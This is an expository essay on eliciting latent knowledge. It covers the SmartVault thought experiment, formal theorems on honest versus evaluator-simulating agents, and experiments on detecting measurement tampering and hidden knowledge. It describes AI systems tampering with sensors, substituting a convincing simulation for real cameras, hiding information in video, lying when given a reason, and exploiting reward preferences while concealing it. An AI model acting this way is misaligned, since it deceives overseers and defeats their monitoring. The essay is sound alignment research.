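The difficulty is that every description in the training data belongs to a sensor that somebody built. Suppose the owner asks about a microphone beside the back door, where there isn't one. A predictor with an accurate model of the vault can infer that the microphone doesn't exist. In the Center's main counterexample, the predictor forecasts what the data will contain, given everything it has observed and the fact that someone typed this description. It therefore treats the description only as a sign that "something funny is going on". The data might contain an empty file, a test entry or a clip that somebody made up.

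Write *x* for what the predictor has observed, *d* for the description and *r* for the reading. Two different functions fit the training data:

- the recorded reading: the probability of finding *r* in the data, given *x* and the fact that someone typed *d*;
- the hypothetical reading: the probability that a sensor fitting *d* would have shown *r*, if someone had installed it and everything else about the night had stayed the same.

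If a burglar walks past the back door, the hypothetical reading is the sound of footsteps, while the recorded reading is probably an empty file. The sensor exists on every training night, so the two functions give the same forecasts and have the same log loss. The Center finds it quite plausible that a well-informed predictor would more naturally learn the recorded reading, because the hypothetical one requires reasoning about a situation that is impossible given the predictor's information, and no training question required that.

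It would not help to make the predictor treat the microphone's existence as an observed fact. Suppose that footage of the back door shows a bare wall. Footage is doctored on one night in 10,000, genuine footage fails to show an existing microphone one time in a million, and doctored footage leaves it out half the time. If the microphone exists, the probability that the footage is doctored is

0.0001 × 0.5 / (0.0001 × 0.5 + 0.9999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.98.

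The predictor would then forecast the sounds of a night when someone has almost certainly tampered with the camera, although the owner was asking about an ordinary night. The owner wanted an intervention, which adds a microphone to the wall and changes nothing else about the night.

A predictor's perfection doesn't help with questions about additional sensors, because it concerns only readings that occur or would occur under some plan. An unbuilt microphone produces no reading, so we can't compute a log loss for predictions about it. A model that has learned the recorded reading makes the best possible forecast in every case that can be scored.

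The owner wants to know whether there were footsteps at the back door. That is a latent variable, and the predictor may well have inferred it, for instance because the same burglar will soon appear on another camera. But to get that answer from the predictor, people would need some reason to think that training had produced a model that reports the sound and not the contents of a file, the same kind of reason they needed to trust a reporter's answer about the diamond.

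### Sensors that the plan would also fool

The owner could avoid asking about sensors that don't exist by adding their installation to the plan. The plan "Install a microphone by the back door, then carry out the rest" could really happen, so a perfect predictor must forecast the recording correctly. But installing the microphone may change how the rest of the plan goes. The plan might include a device that searches the building for sensors and tampers with any it finds. The device would find the new microphone too, and the predictor would correctly forecast a silent recording.

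The Alignment Research Center raises the same difficulty for imagined sensors. If the microphone had existed, the device would have found it, so the correct answer to what it "would have shown" may be a tampered reading. People presumably want to know what it would have shown without tampering. To answer that, the predictor has to separate the sound in the room from the effect of the tampering, which is the distinction people wanted the extra sensors to reveal.

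Some tampering might escape every possible sensor. The Center imagines tiny machines that take apart the objects in a room and replace them with copies that look the same from outside. If someone breaks an egg, the machines produce the sound of cracking and quickly make a yolk. This is a problem only if people would find nothing suspicious in a sequence of actions that builds the machines. The Center leaves it to the proposal's defenders to show that no such sequence is possible.

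A small enough sensor in the right place might detect the first machines before there were enough of them to fake its readings, but someone would have to ask for that sensor's reading at that moment and understand it.

A commenter under the Alignment Research Center's post asks whether tampering is bad if people can never tell the difference and it leaves their minds intact. The respondent sets this question aside and returns to the narrower test of whether the system knowingly gives a wrong answer. If the diamond has been swapped for a flawless copy and the owner asks whether the original is in the room, "yes" is still a wrong answer.

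### Can better questions or better data repair the proposal?

The proposal's failures may not be obvious. Its defender thinks they would be, because the system might produce static when asked about a sensor that doesn't exist, whereas a human simulator produces a convincing falsehood. Static would be a useful warning, but a predictor that forecasts the contents of the data could also forecast a normal-looking recording, if people tend to put one there when they have no real recording.

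To get around the missing sensor, the defender suggests asking the predictor about a thought experiment. Suppose the light passing through a pinhole at certain coordinates hit a plane at certain others, and someone digitised the result in a particular camera's format. What would the file contain? The question doesn't require a real camera, so there is no camera for a plan to hack. The tiny machines could still fake the light itself, but most tampering is less thorough than that.

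However, this replaces the original question about the diamond with one about the light in the room. We can't use real readings to check the answer, just as we can't use them to check a reporter. Once a plan has permanently fooled the real sensors, a lazy predictor may not keep track of the light either.

The defender would therefore construct data to teach the system what such questions mean. For absent sensors, people film the vault with a rotating camera, then mount a microphone on the wall and film the same scene again. They train the system to predict the microphone's recording from the first film, in which there is no microphone. A model that predicts silence for absent sensors has a higher loss than one that predicts what the microphone would record if it were there.

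Another exercise deals with tampering:

1. A robotic arm disables a microphone so that it no longer picks up footsteps.
2. People replace it with an identical working one, and someone walks underneath.
3. People join the two recordings together, with a special signal to mark the period of tampering.
4. They cut the replacement out of the video and train the system to predict the joined recording from the arm's movements and the remaining video.

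A model that predicts the tampering will silence the footsteps will have a higher loss, because the recording contains them. The defender extends the method to sensors that nobody can build. For example, a person shuffles a deck of cards, shows the nine of hearts to the camera and puts it face down on top. The data then include a reading from an imaginary X-ray sensor that correctly identifies the top card.

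These exercises rule out the model that predicts an empty file for every missing sensor. The reply in the comments is that the system may learn to predict the process people used to make the data. People know what the X-ray sensor should show in the card example because they saw the card, and they know there were footsteps in the microphone example because they arranged them. One model might predict what an untampered sensor would show, while another might predict what the people making the exercise would have put in the recording. Both have zero loss on every exercise that people construct correctly.

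The two models differ when people don't know about the kind of tampering involved. If a plan silences the microphone through an unfamiliar effect in its circuits while a burglar walks past, the first model gives footsteps and the second gives silence. In one of the defender's exercises, people build tiny robots and then write readings for an imaginary robot detector. As the reply points out, this closely resembles the strategy in which a human operates the vault and labels what happened, and it has the same weakness.

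The defender anticipates that a model might learn that some sequences are staged, and suggests training a classifier to tell staged sequences from real ones, then improving the staged ones until the classifier can't tell the difference. That would stop a model from recognising staged sequences by their clumsy joins. It wouldn't distinguish between the two models above, because the second can predict what people would have written without recognising that anything is staged.

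### Experiments after the plan

People could ask the predictor what would happen if they investigated afterwards, instead of asking about sensors that don't exist. They might have another AI system design an experiment to show that they have misunderstood the situation, perhaps by guiding them through building an X-ray machine that reveals an empty room. The original plan followed by the experiment is a longer plan, so a perfect predictor can forecast the result before the vault does anything.

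The result still reaches people through some sensor, and the plan may have left no way to repair the sensors. The plan may also have interfered with the means of carrying out the experiment, so that people see something quite different from what is happening or can't act at all. The Alignment Research Center told contest entrants to allow for a case in which the cameras and actuators are disconnected from the world and connected to a convincing simulation. Every experiment then gives a reassuring result, and the predictor forecasts each result correctly.

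The Alignment Research Center gives several reasons why an AI system might ruin the sensors even if it uses them itself. The system may have built other tools or copies of itself to act through. It may alter the video so that it looks harmless to people but contains hidden information the system can use. In some situations, it may have reason to tamper even if it would lose its own ability to act.

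Experiments can also raise false alarms. If people look for an experiment with an alarming result, the search may find one that does the tampering itself, and it may be able to do so for every plan, good or bad. They could try to tell the cases apart by assuming that exposing existing tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch. Suppose, as the Center does, that tampering for 10*N* + 100 steps takes *N* steps to undo. A simple job of 200 steps takes only ten to undo, so a short experiment exposes it. But a job of 3,100 steps takes 300 to undo, which is longer than doing the simple job from scratch. The most heavily tampered vault would then look safer than an untouched one. (The Center's own example is a job of 1,100 steps, but by its formula that takes only 100 steps to undo, so the tampering has to be longer for the argument to work.)

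People might do better to look before the tampering is complete, or to change the plan slightly. If a plan puts a false picture of the diamond on the camera, altering one step might make the picture show something impossible, and anyone could see that it was false. The predictor could forecast the results of thousands of such variations without the vault carrying out any of them.

The Center's counterexample is a plan that works only if nobody changes it. Its first action installs a device that cuts the power to the vault's motors unless the next 50,000 actions match a code computed from them in advance. If people alter action 34,279, the motors stop and no tampering takes place. The predictor correctly forecasts a harmless outcome for every variation, and the original plan still steals the diamond. A person might well find the device suspicious, but the Center thinks the same thing could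 happen less conspicuously in a chaotic environment, where a small change to an early action can affect which later actions are possible.

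## What has been proved about systems that perform perfectly?

Christiano and colleagues argue by counterexample, describing ways training could produce a dishonest reporter. Friedl and colleagues prove theorems about the two central worries, mistaken feedback and equal scores in training. Their theorems concern a single AI system, an *agent*, that both models the world and answers questions about it. Instead of a perfect predictor, they assume a robustly capable agent, which behaves optimally for its objective under every change in the distribution of situations.

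### The weather example as a diagram

Friedl and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams*, which are causal Bayes nets with two extra kinds of node. The agent chooses the table of probabilities for a *decision* node, and the arrows into that node come from whatever the agent can see. A *utility* node gives the agent's score, computed from the nodes that point to it.

In the example of the jammed wind gauge, the wind affects both the gauge and the reading at a second weather station. The agent's answer can depend on the gauge's report and the question. The utility is 1 if the answer matches the second station's reading and 0 if it doesn't.

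Jamming the gauge replaces its table with one that always gives "no wind". Suppose the wind blows on 70 percent of days, the second station is always right, and the agent has no other evidence. An agent that repeats the gauge's report is then right on 30 percent of days, while one that always answers "windy" is right on 70 percent. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that gives a way of answering for each such change. In effect, the agent therefore knows that the gauge has jammed, and a robustly capable agent switches to always answering "windy".

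Some variables in the diagram are observable to the developers and the rest are latent. The developers can base the training reward only on the observable ones. For example, if a town has no second station, the wind there is latent and the reward can't depend on it directly. A training strategy consists of a reward, a way of collecting data and a learning algorithm. It solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge if it produces a robustly capable agent that answers honestly, even about latent variables.

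### Truthful and honest answers

An answer is *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it matches what the agent believes. These definitions require two diagrams, one of the real environment and one of the environment as the agent believes it to be.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time, and repeats a call that is wrong. Another has linesmen who are always right, but he believes someone has bribed them and overrules a correct call. Both referees are honest but not truthful, the first because he lacked information and the second because he misjudged the source of the information he had.

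"What the agent believes" here means the value it considers most likely. In the earlier example where the predictor gave a 49 percent chance of tampering, this coarse standard makes "no" the honest answer to "Did the vault tamper with the sensors?", although the owner would much rather hear the probability. Friedl and colleagues chose single answers partly because language models usually make plain assertions.

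Their Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which the two standards agree. If an agent is in a position to guess a variable correctly, and is capable enough, its best guess is always true, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Friedl and colleagues show that being in this position requires the agent's observations to settle the variable's value, so that whatever the agent sees, one value has probability 1. The referee is not in this position, because his linesmen are fallible.

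The proof relies on the theorem by Richens and Everitt that an agent with low regret after many interventions must have learned a nearly correct causal model. Suppose the agent makes an observation that has probability *p* and occurs only when it is windy. Suppose also that the agent's probability for each combination of weather and observation is off by at most *ε*. The agent then assigns a probability of at least *p* − *ε* to wind together with this observation, and at most *ε* to any other weather together with it. "Windy" is therefore its best guess whenever *ε* is less than *p*/2. Since *ε* shrinks in proportion to the agent's regret, a capable enough agent will guess "windy."

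For an observation that occurs once in a million nights, however, *ε* must be below one in two million. An agent may therefore have to be extremely capable before its honest answers about a rare kind of tampering are guaranteed to be true. The theorem also covers only variables that influence the reward, because Richens and Everitt can recover only those. It does not apply to a note in a locked box, for example, if the note never affects anything the reward depends on.

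Truthful feedback can also encourage honesty in agents that are sometimes wrong. Suppose an infallible video review checks every call after the match, and the referee earns a bonus for each correct one. His best policy is to call whatever he thinks most likely, which is honest even when he is mistaken.

An incentive is not enough, though, as Friedl and colleagues explain by comparison with auctions. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best to bid what the object is worth to them. The bids reveal the bidders' valuations, but only because the auctioneer hands over the object. The owner of the vault wants honest answers after training, to questions whose answers nobody can check or reward. The agent therefore has to acquire, during training, a goal that keeps it honest without the reward.

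### Objectives that agree in training

Friedl and colleagues' main example is an agent that judges whether code is correct. An engineer labels all the training examples correctly. Later the agent judges code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

The agent could have acquired either of two objectives. An answer scores 1 under the first if it is true, and 1 under the second if it matches the engineer's verdict. For working code and obvious bugs, the same answer scores 1 under both. For a subtle bug, "incorrect" scores 1 under the first and 0 under the second, and the scores for "correct" are reversed.

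A training environment is *ambiguous* between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. Two objectives *diverge substantially* if, in some possible situation, every policy optimal for one performs very badly on the other. Lemma 1 concerns a training strategy that might produce any agent that performs optimally in training. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and one that diverges substantially from it, the strategy may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong objective in new situations.

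The proof uses an agent that is optimal for matching the engineer in all situations, including new ones. Its training answers are also optimal for telling the truth, so training does not rule it out. When the code has a subtle bug, the agent says that the code is correct.

The lemma is so general that it doesn't distinguish plausible misgeneralisations, like the human simulator, from absurd ones. Christiano and colleagues mention a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana". The lemma applies to this reporter too, because its record is perfect in data from before 2022. The lemma would also show that no such strategy is guaranteed to produce a digit recogniser that copes with unfamiliar handwriting, yet people train useful ones. Christiano and colleagues set the banana reporter aside because they expect realistic regularization (penalties or limits that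 favour some solutions over others) to exclude it.

### What if the evaluator makes mistakes in training?

The remaining two theorems add the evaluator to the diagram as a node. The evaluator observes some variables and gives an answer, and the agent scores 1 if it gives the same answer. An agent that always gives the evaluator's answer is an *evaluation simulator*. This generalizes the human simulator, since the evaluator could also be a test suite or another AI model.

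The evaluator makes a *learnable mistake* when the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from the best guess about the truth. Suppose the engineer misses 30 percent of subtle bugs and the agent can't tell which. When the agent finds a subtle bug, it expects the verdict "incorrect" with probability 0.7, so the honest answer, "incorrect", earns the most reward. If the engineer misses 60 percent, "correct" earns more. Even at 30 percent, "correct" earns more on the bugs the engineer misses if the agent can recognise them, for example because they all involve memory management.

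By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every agent that is robustly capable by the training reward is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. When the evaluator makes such a mistake, only the evaluator's answer earns the highest expected reward, so an optimal agent gives that answer even though its accurate model of the world leads it to believe a different one.

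The claim about what the agent believes again depends on Richens and Everitt's result, so a perfect score on the training examples alone wouldn't establish it.

The theorem is about optimal agents, and real training may stop well short of the optimum. Harris and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some, but not all, of its errors. Some of the avoided errors may have been too irregular to learn, but the results suggest that a trained model doesn't always copy its teacher as closely as would maximise its reward.

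### What if the evaluator makes none?

Theorem 5.2, the impossibility theorem, shows that a training strategy may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. It assumes that the evaluator never errs in training but would err in some other situation, and that the strategy is *indifferent* between agents that are robustly capable in training.

The proof applies Lemma 1 to the two objectives in the code example. Because the verdicts are always right in training, telling the truth and matching the verdict have the same optimal policies there. Their optimal policies differ where the evaluator errs. One can even choose a situation where every piece of code has a subtle bug, so an agent that imitates the engineer is wrong every time.

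The two theorems imply that developers face a problem whether or not they train on code that the engineer would misjudge. If they include it with the engineer's labels, and the mistakes are learnable, an optimal agent will be dishonest. If they leave it out, an agent may be dishonest when it is later given such code. An evaluator that was right in every possible situation would avoid both problems, but then the developers would not need to elicit the agent's knowledge.

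"May" is a weak conclusion, because the theorem assigns no probability to the bad outcome and would still hold if it happened in one training run in a billion. Friedl and colleagues call an algorithm indifferent if, for all the developers know, it could return either agent. In their abstract, they state the result for every feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour, which is broader than the theorem they prove. A learning algorithm can get all its feedback from an agent's answers and still consistently arrive at one kind of solution, in which case it isn't indifferent and the theorem doesn't cover it.

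### Which assumptions matter?

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's diagram contains the same variables as the real one, and that questions refer to those variables unambiguously, which excludes ontology mismatch. This assumption does little to weaken the impossibility theorem, because a risk that exists even when everyone shares the same concepts is unlikely to disappear when they don't. Theorem 4.1 depends on the assumption much more heavily, because if the agent's model has nothing that corresponds to "diamond", it isn't clear what an honest answer about the diamond would be.

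They also assume that the agent is never wrong about what it observes and draws the correct conclusions from its model. A real system might have an accurate model but lack the computing power to use it, as with the encrypted message that no feasible computation could decode.

Friedl and colleagues' formula also assumes that the evaluator has a correct model of the world, so that it errs only for lack of information. They call this assumption overly optimistic. In the example of the repeated memory reads, people saw the suspicious feature but misjudged what it caused. However, the proofs of Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 use only the evaluator's verdicts, not how it reached them. An evaluator with false beliefs would have more ways to go wrong.

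Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also rely on Richens and Everitt's assumption that the agent's decision doesn't change anything else that the reward depends on. This assumption may fail when the reporter's answers determine which plan the vault carries out, because answering "yes", meaning that there is no theft, can then cause a theft. Friedl and colleagues cite a partial extension to such cases, and Theorem 5.2 doesn't need the assumption.

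The impossibility theorem depends mostly on the assumption of indifference, which is that training might return any agent with a perfect record. If we grant this, and also that an evaluation simulator can have a perfect record, very little remains to prove.

### What do the theorems add to the argument of 2021?

Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 largely confirm the informal argument about wrong labels and equal losses. Christiano and colleagues had also concluded that "leveraging information beyond the behavior seems necessary".

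In the 2021 argument, any human mistake favours the human simulator, whereas the formal version by Friedl and colleagues requires a mistake that changes the best guess about the verdict. They also separate honesty from truth and prove when rewarding one is as good as rewarding the other, which is not part of the earlier argument. They name indifference as a condition, which shows what a solution would have to change.

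The framework has no measure of how complicated an agent is or how long it takes to answer. Since the agent and the developers share their variables, an honest agent only has to look up the right one. The framework therefore can't represent the earlier worry that translating might be harder than imitating, and that training would then favour the human simulator. The theorems show that both kinds of agent are possible, but not which is more likely.

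### Training strategies outside the theorems

Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but they suggest using interpretability, the study of a model's internal computation, to provide feedback that could distinguish between agents that give identical answers. The impossibility theorem also does not apply to the penalties for complexity and computation time that Christiano and colleagues considered, because these penalties favour some agents over others with the same record.

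Another of their proposals penalises reporters that would work with many different predictors. A direct translator depends on the details of one predictor. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, for example, it might check whether the 38th and 187th nodes are equal. If someone rearranged the predictor, the translator would produce gibberish. The human simulator needs only the nodes that represent the video, so it would work with far more predictors and receive a larger penalty.

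Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to this as well, so a strategy can fail even if the theorem doesn't apply to it. A human simulator could store a description of one particular predictor, make a random spot check against it before each answer, and output nonsense if the check failed. It would then work only with that predictor. Storing the description would add little complexity if the predictor were a few physical laws applied to an enormous number of atoms.

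Harris and colleagues also try to influence what a model learns, by telling it how good its evaluator is. In one experiment, a language model assessed whether a user had solved a one-digit addition correctly. When the user was wrong, saying so earned 1 point and agreeing earned *s* points, with *s* between 0.5 and 1.5 in training. Each prompt described how easily the evaluator was swayed. The researchers then tested the model with a description it had never seen in training, of an evaluator that gave no credit for false agreement.

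The rate of false agreement averaged 21.6 percent over nine runs, against 47.9 percent for models trained without descriptions. Six of the nine runs learned to follow the description, and three kept agreeing, as the original model did. The runs differed only in their random seed, so one training strategy produced quite different behaviour in a new situation. However, this isn't a clean case of indifference, because the three unsuccessful runs were probably not optimal in training either, since correcting the user earns more whenever *s* is below 1.

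In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to do without an evaluator of answers. Ward is an author of both this paper and the impossibility paper. The proposed predictor would estimate the probabilities of statements in ordinary language. Its training data would record most texts as "this person wrote X". The statement "X is true" would be a separate, hidden variable that might help explain why the person wrote it. People could then ask whether X is true without asking what someone would say about it.

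A model could still fit the data by treating "X is true" as meaning "people would claim X". Bengio and colleagues expect the model to favor the factual meaning instead, because one fact can explain many people's statements at once. They describe this as a premise that needs empirical support.

They also replace the question of whether training *may* produce a bad system with a bound on the probability that it does:

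P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

When randomly initialised predictors are grouped by loss, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. Training can multiply that share by at most *C*. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies would have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If 1 percent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration, that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and that neither *R* nor *C* can be computed directly in practice.

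Independence matters because a human simulator's wrong answers all come from a single rule, to answer as a person would. If that rule also helps to predict what people write, training might make it much more common, and *C* would be large. Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* should be small because nothing in the training rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. That is a good reason to doubt that training would select for harmful goals, but a human simulator can give wrong answers with no goal beyond accurate imitation. They acknowledge that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since a predictor could hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

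## What changes when the predictor makes mistakes, as real models do?

Suppose the reporter's answer is that the diamond is in the vault, but the owner finds an empty pedestal. If the predictor could not have made its forecast without tracking the theft, the error lies in the reporter, which had access to the right information and gave the wrong answer. If the predictor makes mistakes, it may instead have missed the theft, and the reporter may have accurately reported the predictor's incorrect model of the vault.

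True answers also become harder to interpret. The predictor may wrongly infer that a burglar has taken the diamond and doctored the camera. A human simulator would answer that the diamond is still there, because the predicted video shows it. This answer is true, but only because it is based on the video instead of the predictor's inference, which happens to be wrong.

### Honest errors and lucky answers

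For a yes-or-no question there are four cases.

| | The answer matches the predictor's view | The answer contradicts the predictor's view |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor is right | True and honest | False and dishonest |
| The predictor is wrong | False but honest | True by luck, and dishonest |

I use "honest" here in Friedl and colleagues' sense, and "dishonest" doesn't imply a wish to deceive. Checking answers against the truth doesn't distinguish an honest error from a dishonest answer, or an honest true answer from a lucky one.

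If the predictor is always right about the fact, the bottom row disappears and every false answer is dishonest. Perfect forecasts guarantee that the predictor is right only about facts that it can work out and needs for its forecasts, so a lazy predictor can forecast perfectly and still be wrong about the diamond.

Suppose people check 1,000 answers from each of two systems.

| | System A | System B |
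|---|---|---|
| Predictor right, answer matches its view | 800 | 780 |
| Predictor right, answer contradicts its view | 0 | 170 |
| Predictor wrong, answer matches its view | 200 | 30 |
| Predictor wrong, answer contradicts its view | 0 | 20 |
| **True answers** | **800** | **800** |
| **Honest answers** | **1,000** | **810** |

The two systems are equally accurate, but System A needs a better predictor, while System B, whose predictor is already right 95 percent of the time, needs a better reporter. If both predictors were always right, A would give 100 percent true answers. B would give only 82 percent if its reporter still contradicted correct views at the same rate.

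Honesty alone would not make System A safe to use in the SmartVault, because a search for plans with reassuring answers will find plans the predictor gets wrong, just as it finds plans with mistaken forecasts.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured accuracy and honesty separately in language models. They asked each model about a fact in neutral terms several times and treated a consistent answer as its belief. They then gave the model a reason to say something else, and counted a lie whenever its statement contradicted that belief. Across 27 models, models trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores don't describe current ones, but they do show that a model can have more accurate beliefs without being more honest.

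A yes-or-no table, like the definition by Friedl and colleagues, leaves out how sure the predictor is. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* (2026) defines epistemic honesty as making claims in proportion to their justification, which includes qualifying what is uncertain and withholding what one doesn't know. The paper measures this entirely from behaviour, for instance by whether a model's stated confidence tracks how often it is right. Such a measure can detect a confident false answer, but not whether the answer contradicted something the model knew.

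### When true labels penalise honesty

A predictor's mistakes also make it harder to train an honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues note, for instance, that a human operator who labels what happened may sometimes fool the AI too.

Suppose this happens on 50 of 10,000 nights, and the operator knows what happened and labels every night correctly. On those 50 nights, the direct translator reports the predictor's mistaken view that the diamond is safe. Unlike in the example of the reflection in the display case, training penalises the direct translator even though every label is correct.

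The penalty favours another reporter only if that reporter does better on the same nights, as one that had learned the operator's habits might. If the operator's most ingenious thefts all followed an unusual pattern of door movements, the reporter could answer "gone" whenever it saw that pattern, even if the predictor's model showed the diamond still in place. It would score better than the direct translator but might be useless against a real burglar.

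### Does predicting the sensors make a model learn the truth?

To test an elicitation method, an experimenter needs to know that the model has latent knowledge to elicit. Real models make mistakes, so the experimenter can't infer this from perfect forecasts and needs other evidence.

The experiment closest to the SmartVault is an early one from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). The paper presents four collections of texts, each paired with several yes-or-no measurements of a fact. In one collection, the vault is a list in a computer program and starts with a diamond in it. Lines of code written for a "protector" and a "robber" then change the program. Three measurements check whether the vault contains something shiny enough, whether it contains something hard enough, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the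 contents.

In one example, the robber's code removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard. The protector's code has already overwritten the other two checks so that they always give the expected result. All three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

The researchers trained language models to predict the measurements. In a set of simple cases without tampering, the measurements always agreed with the truth. The methods under test could use these cases, along with harder ones with only the measurements available. The methods then had to distinguish cases where the good result was real from cases where tampering had produced it.

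The models were far from perfect predictors, as the table shows. The values are *AUROCs*. An AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Collection | The fact in question | Predicting single measurements | Predicting whether all are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Is the diamond still in the list? | 0.97 | 0.93 |
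| Stories | Will the AI in the story really reach its profit target? | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Text properties | Does a text meet the last condition on a list? | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Program functions | Is the function correct, or does it only pass its tests? | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Roger and colleagues hoped that a model would have to work out the truth to predict the measurements, since nobody had built that knowledge into the model. They tried to build datasets where this seemed likely, but acknowledge that no simple test can confirm it. Christiano and colleagues make the same inference when they conclude from a model's accurate forecasts that it has worked out the truth.

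As a partial check, Roger and colleagues trained classifiers on the true answers, which the methods under test never received. If a classifier can learn to separate real from fake results using a model's activations, the activations contain relevant information. But retraining the whole network may add information that it didn't contain before. Training only a simple classifier on top avoids much of that problem, but misses any information that the network stores in a more complicated form. They therefore report results for both approaches.

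This check helps separate failures of the methods from gaps in the models' knowledge. On the stories, a classifier trained on the true answers was almost perfect, so the activations held usable information, but none of the methods came close to matching it. The best method looked for signs of failed tampering by learning to recognise cases where the measurements disagreed with each other, then looking for the same signs in cases where they were all positive. On the program functions, the models predicted both the tests and the truth badly, which Roger and colleagues name as the main reason every method scored low. Those scores are weak evidence about the methods, because the models probably had little knowledge to elicit.

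On the diamond collection, four methods clearly beat simple baselines. Roger and colleagues say in one place that these methods nearly matched the classifier trained on true answers and in another that they fell well short of it, so it is unclear how much knowledge remained to be elicited. The tampering in all four collections came from fixed examples, and no system was trying to evade detection.

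### What if the experimenter plants the knowledge?

Experimenters can be more confident that a model knows something if they taught the model that fact themselves. The models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* learned to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make a particular mistake when it mentioned "Bob". In the addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 12 + 21 = 43 correct. The researchers used 12 sets of questions and eight base models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

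To check that the knowledge survived in Bob's cases, they trained a classifier on the true answers there. It reached an AUROC of 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 in Alice's cases. They then ran the test that matters for elicitation. They trained classifiers only on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. The best kind scored 0.79 on average. A classifier that followed Bob's errors scored 0.53, and one trained on the truth in Alice's hard cases scored 0.87. The share of the gap that the method recovered is therefore

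(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76,

or 75 percent before rounding. Without the step from easy to hard questions, the best method recovered 89 percent.

A score of 0.79 is 0.21 short of perfect, but only 0.08 of that counts as a failure to elicit. The other 0.13 is the gap between the best available reading of Alice's cases and a perfect score, and probably reflects ignorance, at least in part. On the questions about who wrote which book, both reference scores were about 0.64, so the formula divides by a number close to zero, and the "share recovered" ranged from −19.47 for one method to 5.38 for another.

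A classifier trained on Alice's cases can learn to predict either the correct answer or the model's output, because the two agree in those cases. This is another form of the ambiguity between the direct translator and the human simulator. When Bob appeared, classifiers on the networks' middle layers usually still predicted the correct answer, but those on later layers sometimes predicted the model's output instead.

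Even when researchers have planted knowledge in a model, they can't be sure what it believes when it gives the wrong answer. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a trigger may change the model's view of which answer is right. A prompt can have a similar effect. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it was very hard to get it to drop the claim, even by telling it to stop role-playing. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest error. For the quirky models, the score of 0.862 shows that information about the truth was still present in Bob's cases, but not that the model treated that information as the truth.

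Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, used a control model to try to distinguish a model that conceals correct answers from one that never learned them. The first model learned correct answers but gave wrong ones when a trigger appeared. The control, called the "naive liar", learned only the wrong answers. Both gave the same wrong answers when the trigger appeared, so any difference between their activations should come from the correct answers the first had learned. Nyoma measured how much of the activity lay outside its eight strongest patterns and found about twice as much in the first model.

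The design of this comparison is more useful than its result, which comes from two small versions of GPT-2 tested on a few dozen simple facts. Only the first model's prompts contained the trigger, which could itself have affected the activations. The second model may also have learned some of the correct answers before its training on wrong ones.

### Secrets that a model will not state

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) planted a secret word in a model by training it to play Taboo, where it gives hints about the word without saying it. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give. Useful hints are good evidence that the model knows the word.

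Karvonen and colleagues tested their Activation Oracles on 20 such models. The oracle named the secret word 21 percent of the time, against 4 percent for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. They also trained models on invented biographies of 100 people and gave the oracle only the activations produced by a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". The oracle correctly identified the person's favourite food, sport or country of origin about 14 percent of the time for the openly available models and 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5.

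The models trained on the biographies answered more than 80 percent of open questions correctly, but they did little better than chance when the same facts appeared in yes-or-no questions. They could use the facts in some situations and not in others, so "knows" and "doesn't know" are too coarse to describe them. The oracle's failures may therefore come partly from the way the models stored the facts.

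An oracle can also succeed without reading any hidden knowledge. In *text inversion*, the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and answers from that text. Anyone who read the text could give the same answer, so the oracle resembles the human simulator. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion a major frustration in evaluating oracles. The biography test makes it harder by giving the oracle only a name.

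Another safeguard is to put the same question to a separately trained reviewer. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented preferences in its reward and never to admit it. One of these preferences was for mentioning countries' populations in brackets, even where irrelevant. Dietz and colleagues added weights that were switched off while the model answered, then switched them on and asked the model to review its answer. They trained these weights on examples that contained none of the invented preferences.

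| Reviewer | Exploiting responses it flagged | Clean responses it passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model without the added weights | 0% | 100% |
| The original model, before it learned the invented preferences | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the added weights | 96.6% | 95.3% |

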